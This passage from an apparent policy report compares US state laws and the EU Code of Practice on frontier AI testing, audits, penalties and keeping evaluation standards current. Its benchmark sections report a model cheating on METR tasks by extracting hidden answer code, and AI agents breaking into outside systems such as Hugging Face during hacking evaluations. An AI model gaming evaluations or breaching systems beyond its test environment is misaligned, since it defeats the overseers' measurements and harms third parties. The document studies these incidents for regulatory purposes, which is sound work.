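New York's legislature originally passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a written protocol that described "in detail the testing procedure" for finding out whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure also had to examine whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. These are much the same techniques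 as those used in elicitation, though the bill didn't use that word. A developer that tested only the version meant for customers would have struggled to comply.

Developers would also have had to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Our provider would have had to keep a record of the 500 tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the settings the model ran under.

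| Topic | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of tests | Detailed testing procedure, including the effects of modification, extra computing power and added software | Detailed account of how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds |
| Test records | Enough detail for replication | No express duty |
| Retention | Time on the market plus five years | Five years, for redacted information |
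| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General | Not mentioned |

The bill required developers to keep test records only "as and when reasonably possible". It gave third parties no right to see the records or use the model, and they couldn't have repeated the tests without the model. The Attorney General could request an almost unredacted copy of the protocol but had no matching right to the test records.

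Even so, the records would have been useful in a dispute. If the Attorney General had sued our provider over its 20% score, an expert could have repeated the test, found the crashed tool and shown how the score rose after a repair. Under the amended law, the provider could discard its logs after release without breaching the RAISE Act, unless it had promised in its Framework to keep them. But it might later need them to show that its statements were reasonable.

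The amended law is stricter in one respect. The June bill prohibited false or materially misleading statements and omissions only if the developer made them "knowingly". The amended law, like California's, doesn't require the state to prove knowledge. The good-faith exception protects an honest developer only if its statement was also reasonable.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from developers, to administer the law. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's side presents the office as a key protection that California lacks. To operate in the state, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, but the statement covers their names, addresses, owners and contacts, not their tests.

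The office's rulemaking power could matter more. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could probably require every release report to give the number of attempts and explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities. Setting a minimum number of attempts would be harder, because the office's rules must implement the RAISE Act, which contains no duty to test to a particular standard. California has no equivalent power. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions of who is covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final law only asks the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature.

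### Can Illinois' auditors judge a test?

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, after the Senate backed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. Section 10 contains the rules on the Framework, release reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal risks. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in another section.

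The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, but the act doesn't require any of them to be such experts. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This sets an outside standard for the audit, but not for the evaluations the auditor reviews.

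Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The first rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it excludes one that gets most of its income from a single developer, because the act doesn't define "financial interest". The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff and explain how the auditor manages them, so readers may learn of such dependence.

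The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check whether a statement was misleading, but the developer would reply that "materials" means documents and records.

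At the end of the audit, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and their rationale, recommend improvements where applicable, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report sets out the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

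The act doesn't define substantial compliance. If our provider allowed five attempts on 495 of its 500 tasks and a software fault cut the other five tasks short, an auditor could reasonably find that it had substantially complied. Allowing five attempts on only half of the tasks would be a material deviation, especially if the score was close to the threshold. Cases between these two are harder and require some technical judgment, because the auditor has to know how much the missing attempts could have changed the result.

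How far the auditor can go beyond checking conformity and judge the quality of an evaluation depends mainly on what the developer promised in its Framework. If the developer promised five attempts, the auditor can count them in the logs. If it promised elicitation "equal to that of a skilled attacker", the auditor has to judge whether the elicitation was good enough. If it promised "appropriate evaluations", the auditor can check that the developer ran some tests and that someone considered them appropriate, but has little basis for disagreeing.

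The auditor can also use the rule against misleading statements to question a published result. If the provider published the 20% score while its internal logs showed 34%, the auditor would find both numbers and would have to consider whether the published report was misleading, even if the Framework was vague. The review of internal controls may also reveal that managers stopped a test early or overruled the engineers. But if nobody at the company tried better elicitation, the records would contain no second score, and an auditor without access to the model couldn't produce one.

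Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they request access to the report, the act again allows redactions. Another provision exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected they might obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is on the market and for five years afterward.

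The Attorney General can seek a penalty for any failure to comply with the Framework, even if the audit report is favourable. That provision doesn't contain the word "substantially". The act also penalises a developer that fails to have the audit done. An unfavourable report isn't a violation in itself, but it would give the Attorney General a list of deviations to investigate.

The auditors will have little to examine at first, because the Illinois Framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028. Most companies will already have Frameworks under California and New York law, so an Illinois audit could reveal breaches of the same promises in those states.

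### California's new laws on auditors

California took a different approach to outside checks on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) summarises his statement as announcing the first standards of their kind in the country, but these are standards for auditors rather than for model evaluations.

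SB 813 sets up what the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls a "voluntary flexible framework" under California's Government Operations Agency. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, verification organisations will assess AI systems and models, and they must have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. In an earlier description of the bill, McNerney's office also said that these organisations must remain independent of the companies they assess, and that working groups would help identify AI safety standards and effective approaches to evaluation.

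The bill changed considerably before it became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes a June 2026 version whose title referred to a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". The chaptered version, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is titled "Independent verification organizations", which suggests that lawmakers moved away from a standard-setting commission and towards rules for assessors.

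AB 1405, whose final title is "Artificial intelligence: auditors: registration" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registered auditor could meet all of these standards and still run an evaluation that isn't thorough, such as a test with too few attempts.

As described here, neither law creates a binding outside standard for evaluating frontier models. SB 813 comes closer, since an organisation that used poor methods might fail the credibility requirement, but a developer can avoid this by not hiring one. The working groups could have an indirect effect if they identified a method and the industry adopted it. Developers would then have to describe in their Frameworks how they approach that method as an industry-consensus best practice, though they could still explain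 that they don't use it.

The two laws could also help developers, who will need competent auditors in Illinois by 2028. A Californian register would make candidates easier to find, but they would still have to meet Illinois' own tests of competence and independence.

### Penalties

In all three states, the Attorney General enforces the main duties by suing for a civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum.

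| Rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Breach of the developer's own Framework | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Failure to have an audit | No audit duty | No audit duty | Covered |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such statement | $1,000 a day, from the new office | $1,000 a day, from the emergency management agency |

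These maximum fines are small for the companies concerned. A large frontier developer had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%. If a new model brings in $1 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $19 million. A developer that cared only about money would therefore pay the fine rather than delay release by a week for more elicitation.

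California lawmakers amended SB 53 to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

The total penalty could exceed the stated maximum, because the maximum applies to each violation and the laws don't explain how to count violations. If a developer runs 20 tests with fewer attempts than it promised, the Attorney General might allege 20 violations, while the developer would argue that it made one mistake. A lawsuit could also force the developer to hand over internal records, which may worry it more than the fine.

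The penalty provisions in all three laws also leave out smaller frontier developers, even though these companies must publish basic release information and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A company with revenue of $400 million that lied about its tests would violate SB 53 without facing a penalty under it, although other laws on false statements would still apply.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

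Whether a developer has breached SB 53 can depend on the wording of its Framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reportedly alleged that OpenAI had breached the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to press accounts, the group read OpenAI's Framework as requiring safeguards at that level in case the model itself acted against the company's intentions, and alleged that OpenAI had released it without them.

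OpenAI reportedly replied that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The allegation is not a legal finding, since only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but it illustrates two weaknesses of relying on a company's own text. First, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then offered the reading under which it had done nothing wrong. Second, if that reading is correct, the duty to add safeguards depends on a test for autonomy. A developer that under-elicited its model in that test could conclude that the safeguards weren't necessary, and SB 53 doesn't specify how thorough the test must be.

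### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, though a federal statute or an agency regulation authorised by Congress can override one. Congress had passed no statute overriding the three laws by late November 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the other two were still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

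SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a court struck down only part of the law, the rest would survive. A federal statute that dealt only with incident reporting, for instance, might leave the Framework duty in place, depending on how Congress worded it.

The states also let developers choose to meet some or all of their state duties by following federal rules. In California and New York, a developer may satisfy the incident-reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal document can count as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The document must include equivalent incident reporting and independent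 audits, and it must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. The act doesn't expressly require it to include a published Framework or release reports. A future federal scheme could therefore replace much of the Illinois law for developers that choose it, even if Congress never pre-empts the states.

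## How fast do evaluation methods change, and who keeps the standard current?

A test can go out of date within months. In 2026, METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds AI benchmarks, each corrected or abandoned a measurement that developers had been using. Nobody designed these measurements for the Code, and skill at mathematics or everyday programming doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, so a faulty benchmark can affect whether a model reaches the public.

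### When the model cheats

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results depending on how it scored cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
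|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval in the middle row is very wide.

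If a provider's Framework required stronger safeguards at 50 hours, the model would be below that tier under METR's standard rule and above it under either alternative. No single rule suits every purpose. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the software, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its programming ability. But it has shown some skill at breaking into systems, so a provider assessing cyber risk shouldn't record the attempt as just a failure.

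METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

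A provider that tested an earlier model in the spring and scored cheating as failure may have done nothing wrong. If that model rarely cheated, a different scoring rule would have given it almost the same score. The provider should search its old transcripts for cheating it missed, and it can't assume the rule will work for its next model.

### When the statistics change

METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time *t*:

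*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a term that penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A very capable model's success rate falls to 50% only near the longest tasks in the set, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the term cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

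The 20% correction mainly affects providers that left no margin for uncertainty. If a provider had set a tier at 10 hours and measured its model at 12, the correction would put the model at 9.6 hours, just below the tier. But METR's uncertainty often extends to about twice the estimate. A provider that compared the tier with the top of that range would have used 24 hours before the correction and about 19 after it, and would have made the same decision both times.

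The note also shows how sensitive a single estimate can be to individual results and the choice of tasks. If METR counts every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to just over 7 hours.

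METR's task set is weakest on long tasks. When METR (2026) released an enlarged version in January 2026, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. A progress report by METR (2026) soon described this version as nearly saturated, meaning that it was almost too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May, just over three months after the release, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A provider could still use the set for a 10-hour tier but needed a different test for a 20-hour tier.

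### When the test itself is broken

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a new version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

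Errors of this kind can hide a model's ability. In the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If all 19 had wrong answers on file, a flawless model could have scored at most 62%. A provider whose biology or hacking test had similar errors would underestimate its model's ability. Until recently, it might have had no practical way to find the errors, because models were not good enough to help with such a review. Now that they are, a provider would find it harder to defend using a test that nobody had audited this way.

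OpenAI changed its advice on coding benchmarks twice in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) dropped SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark the company had published in August 2024, because models had increasingly been exposed to its tasks in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced in September of that year as harder and more resistant to such exposure. In July, less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

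Some of SWE-bench Pro's automatic checks reject correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete solutions. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the whole set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

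A provider that adopted SWE-bench Pro in March 2026 followed a leading competitor's published advice. It would be unfair to call the provider careless because of an audit that came out in July. But the provider can't keep relying on the result once it knows about the audit.

Repairing an old evaluation is often much cheaper than repeating it:

| Change in 2026 | Likely effect on an earlier score | Cheapest useful repair |
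|---|---|---|
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Depends on the scoring rule | Search old transcripts and report the score under each rule |
| METR's statistical correction | Too high for the strongest models | Recalculate from the stored results |
| FrontierMath revision | Probably too low | Regrade old answers where only the answer key changed |
| SWE-bench Pro audit | Too high or too low | Drop the broken tasks and recalculate |

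All of these repairs require the provider to have kept its logs. A provider that saved only the final percentage would have to run the whole test again, and it may no longer have the model version it tested.

Some tests in 2026 also reached systems outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The Commission has asked both companies how they changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These incidents raise the question of whether a state-of-the-art evaluation must include safe containment. The Code's definition of rigour doesn't mention containment, but a model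 that escapes a test network may find the answers outside it, so its score may not be valid.

### How the Code keeps up

The Code deals with such changes by requiring signatories to keep both their Framework and their Model Reports up to date.

Measure 1.3 in the text by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months after it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the Framework, has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment covers how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months and any failures to follow the Framework. The signatory must then update the Framework without undue delay to keep it at least state of the art.

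Annual review is reasonable for general rules, such as who approves a release or how testers treat cheating, but too infrequent for the choice of a particular benchmark. Between February and July, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and then withdrew its recommendation. A signatory that reviewed its tests only every January would have missed both changes.

Measure 7.6 can take effect sooner. It requires signatories to update their Model Reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Point 5 gives examples of such grounds, including developments that materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods or undermine the external validity of tests the signatories have already run.

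A better method may not undermine a signatory's justification if it would have produced the same result, but the signatory needs some evidence of that, such as a trial of the method on a sample of its tasks. If the score rises sharply, the signatory has to update the Model Report.

The update must contain the results of a full risk assessment, although the signatory may reuse any parts that are still appropriate. The Code only suggests finishing "within a reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of the grounds for updating. It gives 20 business days as an example of the time one evaluation needs, so a signatory could easily defend taking a month or two, but not half a year.

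For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It is exempt in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed since the last report
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every identified risk

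Because unchanged models are exempt, the six-monthly duty depends on changes to the model rather than advances in testing. Suppose our provider releases its model in March and a better elicitation method appears in May. If the model stays the same, the provider owes no routine update in September, and its Framework assessment isn't due until the following March. Only point 5 would require it to act before then. The word "changed" fits a change to the model better than a change in what people know about it, though the AI Office might argue that a new technique anyone can use changes what the model can do in practice.

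For developers that release models often, new releases may keep the tests more up to date than any of these deadlines. METR added time horizons for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and April 2026. Under the Code, a signatory must carry out a full assessment before placing a new model on the market, and must finish any update triggered by a deliberate change to a model before releasing that change. A company that releases a new or changed model every two months can therefore replace a broken test often. This is least likely to help with an older model that stays on sale after its developer has turned to newer ones.

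### Who revises the standard?

Outside the companies, several bodies could settle which methods count as state of the art. They work more slowly.

| Source | Revision cycle | Position in late 2026 | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Review at least every two years | Original text of July 2025 | Invitation to sign any new text |
| AI Office guidance | No fixed cycle | Guidance on selected measures | Signatories must read the Code in line with it |
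| European harmonised standards | Usually several years | The Code still fills the gap | Presumption of complying with the Act |
| NIST, the US standards institute | No fixed cycle | Drafts on misuse risk and benchmark testing | No direct effect |
| International network of AI safety institutes | No fixed cycle | Cooperation on evaluation methods | Limited role in identifying risks, if the AI Office endorses it |

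The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office may also propose a streamlined process for updates. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the drafting group had proposed going further, with regular reviews as well as emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. An immediate update would be difficult under the FAQ's procedure, because the Commission shares any new text with signatories "for their consideration" and invites them to sign it. Signatories can decline to sign a stricter version, and they may withdraw from the Code at any time.

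Guidance is faster because it doesn't need new signatures. Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories recognise that the chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office could publish a note next month on how to score cheating, and it would affect how every signatory has to read the existing duty. Guidance can clarify the text but can't add duties that have no basis in it.

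So far, the AI Office has mostly addressed related subjects. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers the session of 17 July 2026. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office explained there that signatories can use data on how people use a model to monitor it after release and reassess its risks. On 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code was published, the European Commission published a detailed report on how to interpret its rules on internal responsibility. A report of similar length on elicitation would probably discuss some methods that were no longer in use when it appeared.

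The chairs also warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, and they called for a technical foresight unit. The AI Office now does at least some of this work. In November 2026, according to Uuk, it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Tracking what models can do is different from tracking how to test them, but both need staff who read new research.

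Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. Experience with high-risk systems suggests they will take a long time to arrive. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the EU postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly to allow time to put the necessary standards in place. Work on those standards began well before any comparable work on model evaluations.

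The US institute NIST published a first draft of its guidance on managing misuse risks in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. A draft on automated benchmark testing followed in January 2026. These documents don't bind developers, even in final form, but they could gain some legal effect through the three state laws, which require Frameworks that address national standards. Under the European Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions.

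The network of AI safety institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, according to Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*. He argues that evaluations should be specified clearly enough for a regulator in one country to interpret results from an evaluator in another. He also sees incident reports as a way to correct the tests, since an incident can show what an evaluation missed. Incident reports would be a better trigger for revision than a fixed date, though they only prompt changes after something has gone wrong.

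### Writing down a moving standard

EU law on industrial pollution has long had to deal with technology that keeps improving. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, large plants such as refineries and power stations need permits based on the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means that an operator in that industry can use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. The standard therefore includes cost, unlike Measure 3.2 of the Code.

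Under the directive, a bureau of the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Seville drafts a reference document on the best techniques for each industry, so operators don't have to identify them on their own. The bureau works with experts from national governments, companies and environmental organisations, who exchange data on how plants perform. The most important part of the document, the conclusions, often sets out the range of emissions that plants achieve using the best techniques. Representatives of the member states vote on the conclusions, and the Commission then adopts them as a binding decision.

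Permit authorities have four years from publication to review existing permits and make sure plants comply. Operators can usually choose their own equipment, as long as their emissions stay within the limits. An authority can allow higher emissions if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the limits disproportionate to the environmental benefit.

The process is thorough and slow. The review of the 2006 reference document for large combustion plants began in 2011, the Commission adopted the new conclusions in July 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years of the previous version.

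Much of that time would be unnecessary for AI evaluations. A power station may have to order filters, shut down its boilers and rebuild part of the site. A provider that has to adopt a new elicitation method needs engineers and computing power, and it can often start the same week. The AI Office also already receives Model Reports, which contain much of the information that the Seville bureau has to collect from plants. A faster version might look like this:

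| Stage | Large combustion plants | Illustrative schedule for AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, consultation and adoption | About six years | 12 weeks |
| Time to comply | Four years | 8 weeks |
| Total | About ten years | 20 weeks |
| Next revision | Target of eight years | Six months |

Twelve weeks would be extremely fast for an EU procedure with outside experts. Even at that speed, the total would be 20 weeks, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only about that long. If the document had named that benchmark when drafting began, the benchmark could have been discredited by the time providers had to use it.

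A reference document for AI should therefore avoid naming benchmarks and focus on practices that last longer. It could require providers to audit a test before using it, report scores under more than one way of handling cheating, and keep the logs needed to recalculate the result. These practices don't depend on a particular set of tasks, and each would have helped in at least one of the 2026 cases.

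It could also copy the method of setting a performance level and letting the operator choose the technique. Suppose the AI Office keeps a reference model that the best-known elicitation methods can bring to 45% on a private set of hacking tasks. Before a provider evaluates its own model, its testers would have to bring the reference model to at least 40%. A much lower score would show that their methods were too weak. This would be easier to check than an argument about research papers. The main weakness is that testers might tune their methods to the reference model, so the AI Office would have to replace both the model and the tasks regularly.

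Providers may also treat a written document as all they have to do until the next revision, a drawback that the open standard avoids. A provider that followed the document in January would have little reason to try a better method in March. The AI Office could reduce this problem by giving each document an expiry date and keeping the general duty in Measure 3.2 in force alongside it.

### Could providers keep the standard low together?

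Providers have some control over the standard they must meet, because a method becomes best practice under the Code only once they accept it. If none of them accepts an expensive new test, best practice does not change. Martino Lena makes the broader criticism that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that providers partly set these definitions through their own criteria and internal know-how.

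The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, whatever methods providers accept. This largely answers the objection that the industry sets its own standard. An academic team or an organisation such as METR can advance the state of the art by publishing a better method, even without companies' approval. The required level of elicitation also depends on what attackers could do, which can change without industry agreement. The objection is stronger for safeguards, where best practice is sometimes enough.

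Competition law provides another check. In July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An agreement among AI companies not to use better tests could raise a similar problem. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods, so cooperating to improve tests isn't suspicious in itself.

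But even without an agreement, each provider may notice that the others haven't published anything better and decide not to be the first. Competition law generally doesn't prohibit this. Providers also have the best access to their own models, and if they all keep their strongest methods secret, outsiders will think the forefront is less advanced than it is. External evaluators reduce this risk only if providers give them enough access and time to develop their own methods. The AI Office can help by comparing Model Reports. If one signatory describes a method that doubles the scores on hacking tasks and four others don't mention anything like it, the AI Office can ask those four why, although confidentiality rules may stop it from sharing the details.

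### Does a better method punish its inventor?

Suppose a provider invents an elicitation method that adds two weeks to each evaluation, and learns from it that its older tests were too weak. It has to use the method on its next model, and under point 5 of Measure 7.6 it may also have to update the Model Reports of models already on sale. A rival that never looked for a better method has none of this extra work, so a company that wants to keep its costs down might cut its research on evaluations.

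Recital (f) of the Code states that the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art, and that if a provider achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, others should recognise this as an advance and consider adopting it. A new method can therefore reduce the work of evaluation. For instance, if a provider showed that 100 well-chosen tasks give as precise a result as 500 random ones, it would save weeks of work on every model.

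If a provider invents a method that makes testing more expensive, it alone bears the added cost while the method is secret. Once it publishes the method and others confirm that it works, rivals have to match the method's effect too, so the inventor is no longer at a disadvantage. The standard thus gives providers a reason to publish what they find. They should be careful with methods that would help attackers, but could share those privately with other signatories, the AI Office and external evaluators.

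The inventor of a new method is still the first to bear the cost of retesting older models. The AI Office could ease this without changing the Code, because the Code only requires updates within a "reasonable" time. It could announce that a provider that promptly shares a new method has, say, three months to apply it to models already on the market, unless early results point to a serious danger. A provider that kept the method to itself would not get the extra time.

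## How have other laws enforced open or moving standards?

Data security law also sets a technical standard that keeps rising. Under Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations that handle personal data must protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation. The article gives encryption as an example but doesn't prescribe a password length or a type of firewall. It also requires organisations to test regularly, where appropriate, whether their measures work. Courts and regulators have had to decide what this duty requires in particular cases, usually after something has gone wrong.

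### When hackers get in

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data online. The data belonged to more than six million people, according to the law firm activeMind.legal. Many of them sued. One claimant asked for about €500 in damages for the fear that someone would misuse the data. In that case, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice how to judge whether the agency's security had been good enough.

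The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21) on 14 December 2023. A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), calls it the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

The Court held that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's measures were inappropriate. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, and even suitable security sometimes fails. The Regulation also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, which would be impossible after a breach if the breach itself proved non-compliance. The duty therefore works much like a process obligation.

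According to the law reporter ICLR, however, a court can't just check how the organisation intended to comply. It must examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what practical effect they had on security. Suppose a hospital's written policy requires every employee to confirm each login on a phone, but the hospital has exempted its administrators because they found it annoying. A court that read only the policy would find it sound and miss that the accounts attackers want most lack this protection.

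The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures (Clifford Chance, 2023), and the court then checks whether they were suitable.

The Court also held that, in an action for damages, the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. This makes sense because the organisation has the logs and knows what it installed, while the claimant usually knows only that the data leaked. An expert's report isn't always necessary, and a national court can't assume that a favourable one is enough.

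This rule on the burden of proof concerns compensation, whereas a regulator that wants to impose a fine normally has to prove the infringement. In a different case nine days earlier, the same Court had held that regulators can fine a company under the Regulation only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

The ruling doesn't bind anyone applying the AI Act, but its reasoning fits the Act well. Suppose a criminal group uses a model for an intrusion that the provider's tests had found to be beyond its abilities. The attack would show that the tests had missed something, but not that the provider had been careless. A court that followed C-340/21 would look at how many attempts and which tools the testers gave the model, and whether they investigated its failures. A promise of "rigorous elicitation" in the provider's Framework wouldn't be enough if two engineers had spent only an afternoon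 on that work.

### Fines for missing measures

Regulators have made open security duties enforceable by naming the particular measures a company lacked.

In June 2018, attackers entered British Airways' network using the login details of a supplier's employee. The account had no multi-factor authentication, which would have required proof of identity besides the password. The attackers found an administrator's password stored in plain text, and later diverted customers' card details to a website they controlled. The airline didn't notice for more than two months, until an outsider alerted it. The attack affected more than 400,000 customers.

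The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which was still applying the EU Regulation at the time, fined the airline £20 million in October 2020. It named measures that could have prevented the attack or limited the damage:

- giving users access only to the applications and data their jobs require
- multi-factor authentication for employees and suppliers
- thorough testing, in the form of simulated attacks on the company's own systems

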